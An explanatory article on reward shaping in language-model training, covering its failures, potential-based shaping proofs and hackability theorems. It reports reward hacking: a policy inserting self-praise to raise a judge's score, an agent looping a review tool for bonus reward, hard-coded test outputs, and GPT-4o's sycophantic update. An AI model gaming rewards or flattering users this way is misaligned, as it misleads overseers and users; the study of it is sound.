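# Shaping rewards in language-model training: the failures they can introduce, the guarantees available and the tests

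## Shaping rewards and how language models are trained with them

Reward shaping means adding an extra reward to the one a learning system already receives, to speed up or steer its learning. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Developers of large language models use reward shaping in the later stages of training. For example, they might reward a model for correct answers and add smaller rewards or penalties for layout, length, language or tone. These additions can introduce new failures that make the model worse at what its developers wanted, and this has happened in practice. Some types of added reward have been proven to leave the best behaviour unchanged, but the strongest of these guarantees are narrower than people often assume.

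Some of the failures are crude. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), a study of how to make reasoning models more concise, added an explicit length penalty to rewards for accuracy and format. Under both weightings tested, the length reward rose to its maximum, accuracy fell to zero and the model produced cut-off, degenerate text.

That failure would show up in a plot of accuracy, but one at OpenAI was harder to detect. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT‑4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. Its offline evaluations and user tests had mostly looked good. The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting this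 behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its account does not separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes shaping as a way to speed up or bias learning "without substantially altering the optimal policy", and lists rewards for length and format among its examples. Potential-based shaping, in which the added reward depends only on changes in a number assigned to each state, is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. That guarantee does not cover an ordinary penalty for long answers, which is not potential-based.

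### The training loop

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They usually then train it on examples of good answers, before moving on to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, they give the model a prompt, sample one or more responses, score them, and change the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. They repeat this with new prompts, often for thousands of steps.

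The vocabulary comes from older work on games and robots. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The *state* is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and an *action* is the choice of the next token. Only the policy is random, since the next state is always the old one with the chosen token added at the end. An *episode* is one complete response, which stops when the model emits an end marker or hits a length limit.

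A *reward* is a number that the training system assigns to an action or a whole response. The *return* is the total over the episode, $G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In most language-model training, every reward is zero until the last token and $\gamma$ is 1, so the return is the final score. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount below 1 shrinks the final reward of a long response more than that of a short one, so it acts as a length penalty even though none is listed among the rewards.

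The final score can come from a learned reward model, a rule, or a language model acting as judge. To build a learned reward model, developers collect pairs of responses, ask people (or another model) which one is better, and train a network to give the preferred response the higher score. A rule produces a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes: 1 if the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A language model acting as judge scores responses against written criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses this method for tasks that are hard to verify. It drops the older kind of reward model, which outputs only a number, and trains the policy network itself to do the judging.

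A policy's score from a learned reward model can rise while the policy gets worse at a task. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the score from its helpfulness reward model went up as the policy's results on Codeforces programming problems went down. DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, and it confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Programs that check answers are harder to exploit than learned reward models, but they check very little. A verifier that compares only final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a flaw of the same kind as the biases of a learned reward model.

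### From reward to update

A raw score is a poor guide to how far to change the model, because a score of 1 means little on a question the model always gets right. Training algorithms therefore use the *advantage*: how much better than some baseline a response or step scored. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later models, takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ responses, 16 in DeepSeek-R1's case, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each

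$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is correct, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the first response and lowers it for every token in the others. If three of the four answers are correct, each correct one gets about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

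Added rewards go through the same subtraction of the group mean, so a bonus of 0.1 for tidy formatting has an effect only when some responses in the group earn it and others don't. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the subtraction but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which matters when several rewards are applied to the same group.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected return from each point in a response and uses that estimate as the baseline instead of a group average. Like GRPO, it clips each update to limit how far a single step can move the policy's probabilities.

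Many developers also charge the policy for drifting. A *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the model as it stood when this stage of training began. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the price of drift. A high price keeps the model near the kind of text it already produced, where a learned reward model is likely to be most reliable.

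Reasoning models are now trained with a weak KL penalty or none. *DeepSeek-R1* set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it moves in total. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, removed the penalty altogether because the policy moved far from the reference anyway and keeping a second model in memory took too many resources. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The KL penalty therefore can't be relied on to contain the side effects of a reward added to this kind of training run. Under PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the sum may discourage long responses.

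### What developers add

*Magistral* gives exact reward values in its "Reward shaping" section. A response must put its reasoning between a pair of tags and its answer in a set place, such as a box for mathematics, so that the grading program can find the answer. A response in this format gets 0.1, and any other response scores 0 without further grading. A correct answer adds 0.9. A response loses up to 0.1 as it nears the maximum length, to warn the model that the hard cut-off is close. It gets another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. Mistral added this last reward because the model in early experiments mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in responses that were coherent but not what users would want.

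These amounts determine how much correctness can be traded for the extras. A correct response scores at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so no combination of the extras lets a wrong answer outscore a right one. However, average reward over many responses can still rise while accuracy falls. Correctness is worth 0.9 and avoiding the full length penalty is worth 0.1, so a terser style that always avoids the penalty raises average reward if it lowers accuracy by less than about 11 percentage points.

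Agents, which work through many rounds of tool use, tend to be trained with more shaping rewards. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its coding agent with rewards for coding style and communication, and with penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a penalty for effort, measured in tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that the agent is quick on easy requests without giving up on hard ones. Partway through training, the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. Cursor says that it occasionally adds behaviour rewards in response to such behaviour.

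Other rewards score intermediate steps, because a single score at the end of a long response doesn't show which step went wrong. A *process reward model* scores each step in a chain of reasoning. *Thomson* (2026) describes a two-stage method for training research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find. The first stage gives separate rewards for planning, retrieval and reporting decisions, and the second rewards the quality of the finished report. The rewards include the share of tool calls that succeeded and a judge's assessment of style, with flowing prose preferred to bullets and tables.

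Developers choose shaping terms task by task. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers five training runs on one model. Two used no shaping. Another combined a penalty for long turns, a reward floor for responses that hit the cut-off, and two terms that discouraged excessive persistence. In one run, a response longer than 32,768 tokens could lose up to 0.25 in reward, but only if its reward was no higher than its group's average. This is an example of *gating*, which means applying an added term only when a more important condition does or does not hold.

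### What the developers want, the base reward and the added term

The function $r^*(x, y)$ measures how well a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ serves the developers' real purpose, but nobody can compute it. The *base reward* $R(x, y)$ stands in for $r^*$ and is the reward used before any shaping, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The *shaping reward*, or added term, $F$ is meant to speed up or steer learning, and the model trains on $R + F$. *Reward hacking* means getting high reward through behaviour that fails the reward's intended purpose, and it can exploit either $R$ or $F$.

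Errors can therefore enter in two ways. $R$ may rank responses differently from $r^*$, and $F$ may change which policies are best under $R$. A proof of *policy invariance* rules out the second error by showing that exactly the same policies are best under $R + F$ as under $R$. The proof does not involve $r^*$, so any flaws in the base reward $R$ remain.

Whether invariance is desirable depends on why the developers added the term. They usually add a step score to speed up training, and would be content if the model ended up where the base reward alone would have taken it. The language reward is meant to change the model's final behavior. When DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model, the language of the reasoning stayed consistent, mathematics scores held up and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores in exchange for readable reasoning, which the accuracy check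 did not reward at all. An invariant version of the term would have defeated that purpose. When developers combine rewards for several separate ends into a single training reward, the result is more clearly called a *composite reward*. DeepSeek-R1's last stage used one that summed rewards for reasoning, for general helpfulness or safety, and for language.

Separating $R$ from $F$ in a real system can take some care. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the length penalty is inside the reward model, as a deduction from its confidence that a response is the better one, so a reader who looks only for a separate length term will miss it. Also, not every unwanted trend is reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that responses grew rapidly under the base reward alone, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, which was not shown to the judge. The paper concludes that this was not reward hacking,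 and describes a small bonus for brevity that was added to reduce the waste.

*How2Everything* (2026) describes training models to write how-to instructions, with an automatic judge's pass-or-fail verdict as the base reward. With a second reward for staying close to the length of a reference text, Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 48.6 on the judge's benchmark with answers of about 97 tokens. Without it, the model scored 67.0 with answers of about 149 tokens, about 50% longer than the references. The developers attributed the higher score to verbosity hacking, although we can't tell from scores and lengths alone how much of the extra text was useful. If they are right, the base reward was at fault, and the length reward helped by changing which policy was best. A shaping term proven to leave the best policy unchanged would still have favored the padded answers.

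## How an added reward can change which behaviour pays best

A shaping reward pays for anything that raises its value, including behaviour its designers never considered. To find out what it pays for, developers have to compare total rewards. Suppose response $y$ beats response $y'$ under the base reward $R$, and the added term $F$ has weight $w$. The worse response overtakes the better one when $R(y') + wF(y')$ exceeds $R(y) + wF(y)$, or

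$$w\,\bigl(F(y') - F(y)\bigr) > R(y) - R(y').$$

The left side is the extra shaping reward that $y'$ collects, and the right side is the base reward it gives up. Suppose the base reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tone is scored between 0 and 1. If a curt correct answer scores 0.2 for tone and a charming wrong one scores 0.9, the wrong answer earns more total reward only if the weight $w$ is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A weight of 0.1 is well below that. A shaping term that counts something has no fixed maximum, so even a small weight can favour the wrong answer. At 0.05 per cited source, a wrong answer with 21 more citations than the correct one earns more.

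The inequality also holds for policies, with average returns in place of the rewards for single responses. This version matters more in training, because a model can only learn a policy that produces correct responses some of the time.

### Repeatable income

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to later accounts, an extra reward for progress towards the goal led the program to ride in loops, collecting the reward indefinitely. A loop takes the bicycle towards the goal on one side and away from it on the other, so the program gains reward by looping only if the reward for approaching exceeds any penalty for retreating.

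Circling can also come from a flaw in the base reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing program that went around in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The reward was the game's own score, with no shaping term added.

A small example shows how strong the pull can be. An agent starts at A, can move back and forth between A and B, and can leave B for a goal that pays 1 and ends the episode. The developers add a bonus of 1 for each arrival at B, to encourage the agent to go that way. With a discount of 0.9, going straight to the goal earns $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. Moving between A and B forever earns

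$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26.$$

The agent earns the most reward by never finishing. Finishing becomes the better plan only if the bonus is below about 0.21, the value at which the two plans earn the same. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. When the agent leaves B, their fix deducts what it gained by arriving.

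Language-model training usually has a cap on length and no discount, which changes the result. With 20 moves and no discount, the agent does best by going back and forth until it reaches B for the tenth time on move 19, then stepping to the goal on move 20. This earns a total reward of 11, compared with 2 for going straight to the goal, so the agent still completes the task but as late as possible. A reward for each reasoning step can encourage a model to pad its reasoning in the same way.

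In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to make slide presentations and encountered a reward that the model could collect repeatedly. The model had up to 35 turns and could call 14 tools, for jobs such as searching the web, writing a slide or reviewing the deck. Its reward at each step was the change in the deck's quality score plus a small adjustment: 0.01 for a successful call, 0.1 for successfully finalizing the deck and −0.02 for a failed call. The review tool always reported success, even when there was no deck to review, so the model could collect the 0.01 every time it called that tool.

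After 200 training steps, the model finished 46 of 48 test presentations, with an average quality of 0.724, up from 0.544 before training. By step 300, it took two useful actions and then called the review tool on the other 33 turns. By step 1,000, it called the tool on all 35 turns, made no slides and collected a reward of 35 × 0.01 = 0.35. Average training reward rose throughout the collapse, from about −0.6 around step 200 to about −0.1 after step 400, so a developer watching only that curve would have seen steady improvement.

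### A changed best policy or a trap

Even with the bonus, a completed deck can still earn more than an empty one under the paper's formula. Changes in quality add up to the final quality, so a deck scoring 0.724, finished in 22 successful turns, earns 0.724 for quality, 0.21 for the first 21 calls and 0.1 for finalizing. The total is about 1.03, nearly three times what the review loop earns. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam call the loop a "local optimum", meaning that small changes in behaviour lower the reward even though a larger change would raise it.

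The bonus did change the best policy, though less drastically. An agent that builds the same deck, fills its spare turns with pointless reviews and finalizes on turn 35 earns about 1.16. The paper describes its step rewards as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. That description fits the reward for the change in quality but not the bonus, since a review earns 0.01 without changing the deck.

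Other features of the training help explain why the model got stuck. The reward used for the updates subtracted 2 for output the program couldn't parse and 1 for a failed tool call. If a new slide would raise quality by 0.1, trying to make one has a higher expected reward than a harmless call that scores zero only when fewer than about one attempt in eleven fails. A model that still makes frequent mistakes therefore gets more reward in the short run by not trying. The developers also sampled only two responses per group, in which case GRPO gives the higher-scoring one an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however small the difference between their scores. They used no KL penalty either, so the training didn't penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour.

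To tell the two cases apart, developers can write out the behaviour they want, score it with the full training reward and compare its total with the trained policy's. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the learning process is at fault, and it may help to use better starting examples, larger groups or milder penalties for failed attempts, or to stop training earlier. If the intended behaviour scores lower, developers have to change the reward, because a better learning algorithm will only find the bad behaviour sooner.

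A training run may also look healthy because it hasn't yet reached the bad behaviour that scores highest under the flawed reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that some known examples of reward hacking are not optimal under the flawed reward, and that better optimization often brings sudden changes in behaviour. They cite a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

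### Partial credit for failing

Partial credit can make it worthwhile for an agent to give up on the main task, even if it can collect the credit only once. In the version of the bicycle example in Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the agent gets a reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent can protect that reward by riding in circles. In another example, a soccer robot with an extra reward for getting the ball "vibrates" against it and never tries to score. Parr notes that developers could try to balance the sizes of the rewards, but that this is tricky in practice.

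The effect of an added reward is hard to judge, partly because comparing single responses can make the reward look safer than it is. Suppose a coding model gets 1 if its program passes all ten tests, plus 0.5 times the fraction of tests passed. A correct program earns 1.5. A program that hard-codes the expected output of eight tests earns 0.4, so a correct program always scores higher than this one.

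On a hard problem, an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise passes two tests, so its average reward is $1.5p + 0.1(1 - p)$. Hard-coding eight tests always gets 0.4, which is more whenever $p$ is below about 0.21. Without partial credit, the honest attempt would have the higher average reward even if its chance of success were small. The added term therefore does the most harm on problems the model can't yet solve reliably, which are also the ones where developers most want partial credit to help.

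### Scores that reward something unintended

A reward can also contain a term that nobody wrote. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a computer environment will return after an agent acts, such as the output of a terminal command. A language model acting as judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, for a total of 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave it 0 or 25. The developers weighted the judge's score and the program's score 9 to 1.

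The policy learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions that triggered higher marks. Neither made the predictions more accurate. The judge's score in effect measured accuracy plus a bonus for sounding accurate, and the switching condition applies to that hidden bonus as it would to one the developers had chosen.

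The developers responded in three ways. They relied on the checking program, which praise can't influence. They had the judge mark predictable content by exact match, so that praise there earned nothing. They also extracted the prediction from the rest of the response so that the judge wouldn't see the model's reasoning. The program's influence is limited, however. If the 9-to-1 ratio is a weighting of the two scores, a correct verdict from the program adds 2.5 points out of 25. Praise would outweigh that if it raised the judge's average mark by more than about 0.56 on its five-point scale, and where no program exists, this safeguard is missing altogether.

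Wang and colleagues class this kind of failure as exploitation of the evaluator, and distinguish it from the amplification of surface features such as length or flattery. Someone choosing a reward can easily measure a feature like length in advance, but may discover a judge's weaknesses only after a policy has exploited them.

### When raising one reward can lower another

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to train on one reward in place of another. They write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

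$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return from one reward and lower the return from the other. Otherwise they are *unhackable*. A pair is always unhackable if one of the rewards is *trivial*, meaning that every policy in the set gets the same return from it, or if the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning that they put the policies in the same order, ties included.

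Their main theorem is that if a set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that its policies can vary in every direction, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are also equivalent on it. This condition holds for the set of all stochastic policies, the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Ignoring poor or very random policies therefore doesn't make non-trivial rewards unhackable unless they are equivalent.

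The proof relies on expected return being linear in a policy's visit counts. If $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's expected return is the sum of $R(s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a)$ over all states and actions. A small change in the policy shifts these counts, and the return under each reward changes in proportion to the shift. Unless every shift moves the two returns in the same direction, some shift raises one and lowers the other.

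For example, suppose the base reward is 1 for a correct answer and a brevity bonus adds 0.1 for any short answer. A policy that always gives long, correct answers has a return of 1 with or without the bonus. A policy that always gives short answers, 95% of them correct, has a base return of 0.95 but a return of 1.05 with the bonus. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the combined return and lowers the base return, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. But the best policy under the combined reward, which always gives short, correct answers, is also best under the base reward. Showing that a pair is hackable is therefore a much weaker result than showing that the bonus changes the best policy.

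If the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable pair of rewards that is neither trivial nor equivalent, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues proved this result but left out the condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds. The condition rules out sets of only two policies, for which a second reward can only keep their order (equivalent), reverse it (hackable) or make them equal (trivial). Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that picks a fixed set of rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

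The choice of policies can greatly narrow a guarantee against reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward and the true one are not hackable relative to a set of two policies, the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy. This means that the best policy under the repaired reward can't beat the reference policy on that reward while doing worse on the true one. The proof doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training produces.

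The general theorem doesn't imply that a given training run will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and call their own definition arguably too strict. The definition counts any reversal, however slight or unlikely to be reached in training. It also counts cases where a policy has a low training reward and a high true one, which are usually harmless because training is unlikely to find such a policy. They mention experiments by other researchers in which optimizing a hand-built reward led to hacking in five of nine settings.

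The theorem does not directly cover a real language model. The network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of text and next token, so the policies it can represent form a lower-dimensional subset of all stochastic policies, which contains no open set. Whether unhackable pairs exist on that subset depends on its shape. In the brevity example, however, a model only needs to be able to shift probability among three responses to trade accuracy for the bonus. The theorem shows that a non-equivalent reward is not safe merely because it looks like a simplified version of the right one. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it produces an equivalent reward.

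### Small changes in reward and large changes in policy

The switching condition has a threshold, so a small increase in weight can change which response is best. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy depends on the rewards. If no single reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the best achievable return from any point changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but the policy that achieves it can change abruptly. When two actions tie exactly, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the only best choice. Xu proves that the best policy doesn't jump when the best action is unique in every state and remains so for all nearby rewards.

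Xu assumes a discount below 1. At 1, the usual setting for language models, the bound becomes infinite. The conclusion still holds if only the final score changes, and by at most $\varepsilon$, because each response's return then changes by at most $\varepsilon$, and so does the best return. A response whose return exceeds every other response's by more than $2\varepsilon$ also remains the best.

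Verifiable rewards produce many exact ties, because every correct answer gets 1, whatever its length, tone or reasoning. Xu points out that this leaves many equally good policies, so a small added term can determine which is best. A tiny bonus can therefore make one style the only best one among correct answers, which is often why developers add it. The same bonus can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one, because the gap there is 1. The abrupt changes in the best behaviour are therefore mainly in qualities that the base reward ignores, and whether they do harm depends on how much the developers care about those qualities.

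Xu's theorems apply to policies that are exactly optimal, which training seldom reaches, but each GRPO update is similarly sensitive to small differences in reward. If four responses are all correct and one earns a bonus of 0.001, dividing by the standard deviation gives that response an advantage of about 1.73, ignoring the small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero. A lone correct answer among three wrong ones gets the same advantage. DeepSeek-V3.2 omits the division, which would reduce the advantage of the response with the bonus to 0.00075.

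The direct experimental evidence for the cliff is suggestive. Xu reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each. A second model had a slightly modified safety reward model but was otherwise trained the same way. Its results on safety and values benchmarks differed markedly from the first model's. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts, with the reward models unchanged, also made a large difference. The comparison has one model per condition, so it can't separate the effect of the modified reward from ordinary variation between runs, which Xu describes as common. The modification, though described as slight, may also not be small in the sense the theorem requires. Xu acknowledges that the theory has not been systematically validated in experiments.

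Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, removes the jumps. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the best return available after that action and $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more sharply the policy responds to changes in $Q$. Raising one action's $Q$ by 0.01 multiplies its odds against another by about 1.1 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.001. In the second case the policy still changes continuously, but so steeply that a developer adjusting the added reward would hardly notice the difference from a jump.

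## Potential-based shaping and its proof

Potential-based shaping takes back the reward for reaching a state when the agent leaves it. The amounts come from a potential function $\Phi$, whose value for each state is usually an estimate of how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the base reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount that the learner uses. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best under $R + F$ exactly when it is best under $R$, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and a discount below 1. With no discount, it also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state that pays nothing more and has a potential of zero.

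In the earlier example, a bonus of 1 for each arrival at B made circling between A and B forever better than leaving B for a goal worth 1. Suppose the developers replace that bonus with the potentials $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 1$ and $\Phi(\text{goal}) = 0$, and keep the discount of 0.9.

| Move | Base reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
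| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

A trip from A to B and back now earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, however often the agent repeats it. Going straight to the goal earns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, as it did without shaping. The agent still gets 0.9 immediately for its first step towards the goal, so the shaping can guide it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common misreading by explaining that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive reward, and that only their discounted sum gives the agent no reason to circle.

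### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The first three shaping rewards in an episode, with their discounts, add up to

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr].$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. Sums that collapse in this way are called telescoping sums, and after $T$ steps the result is

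$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the episode goes on, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return from $s_0$ changes by the same amount and the policies stay in the same order. If training uses many starting states, each policy's average return falls by the average potential of those states, which is again the same for all policies.

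Potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. For example, if a policy's return is within 0.01 of the best under the shaped reward, it is also within 0.01 of the best under the base reward.

The same argument works from any later state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. With shaping, it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

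The subtracted amount depends on the state but not on the action, so shaping doesn't change which action is best. At B, going to the goal is worth 1, and going back to A before returning and finishing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Shaping turns these values into 0 and −0.19, which are still 0.19 apart. Ng and colleagues proved this result with the Bellman equation, which expresses the best value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted best value of what follows. They showed that $Q - \Phi$ satisfies this equation for the shaped task.

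The formula also suggests that a good choice for $\Phi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$. The best shaped return is then zero from every state, and the agent can choose well by comparing immediate rewards. In the example, the potentials would be 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Moving from A to B or from B to the goal then gives a shaped reward of 0, while turning back from B gives −0.19.

Designers don't know these values in advance, so they estimate them. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which each move earned a reward of −1 and went as intended about 80% of the time. As the potential, they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and they combined the number of flags collected with an estimate of the steps required.

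Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of the formula, which can bring the loop back. With $\Phi(B) = 3$ and no discount in $F$, arriving at B adds 3 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 3. For a learner with a discount of 0.9, each round trip is worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, and circling forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 1.58. Going straight to the goal is worth only 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.2.

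### Why other forms can fail

The second half of the theorem, often called necessity, is that if $F$ can't be written as a potential difference, then there is some environment and some base reward $R$ for which no policy that is best under $R + F$ is best under $R$. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces this wording, which doesn't imply that this happens for every environment and base reward.

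A shaping term that is not potential-based can change which route is best. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from the same state to the same later state, and the added term totals 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A potential-based term would have the same total on both. If the base reward favours the second route by 0.1, adding the term puts the first route ahead by 0.1. The same term does no harm if the base reward favours the second route by 0.5, because the second route stays ahead.

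The simple arrival bonus in the A–B example is not potential-based, but it is also harmless if it is small enough. Ng and colleagues allow for this by saying that other transformations may fail "unless further assumptions are made". A developer who knows enough about the environment and the base reward may therefore be able to defend a term that isn't potential-based, but only with a separate argument.

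The original result assumes that the designer doesn't know which moves are possible. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proved that potential-based shaping remains the only safe choice even if the designer can rule out some moves, such as jumps between distant squares of a grid. The proof requires that if a state can lead to two different next states, there are different actions that could lead to them. The shaping term must also be safe for every base reward and for all probabilities of the remaining moves. For a designer with one particular task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterised the full set of reward changes that keep the task's best policies.

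### Episodes that end

In an episode that stops after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains and depends on where the agent finishes, and so on what it did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, entering the first gives a shaped reward of $1000\gamma$ and entering the second gives $100 + 10\gamma$. The shaped reward is therefore higher for the end state with no reward of its own whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

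Grześ fixes the problem by setting the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode, including when a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the potentials of the second-to-last states can differ in the same way.

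The harmful bonus in the A–B example fails to qualify as potential-based shaping only because the goal's potential isn't zero. The bonus pays 1 for each move from A to B and nothing for other moves, which fits the formula exactly if A and the goal both have potentials of about −5.26 and B has one of about −4.74. An agent that finishes has the goal's potential, discounted by two steps, added to its total shaping reward, while an agent that circles forever avoids this deduction. Requiring a potential of zero at the goal can look odd in practice, since designers naturally give the goal the highest potential. With the goal at zero, the last step to success has a negative shaping reward, which takes back what the agent gained on the way.

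### A potential as a starting guess

For some learners, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved this for Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each move, Q-learning shifts the estimate for that state and action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

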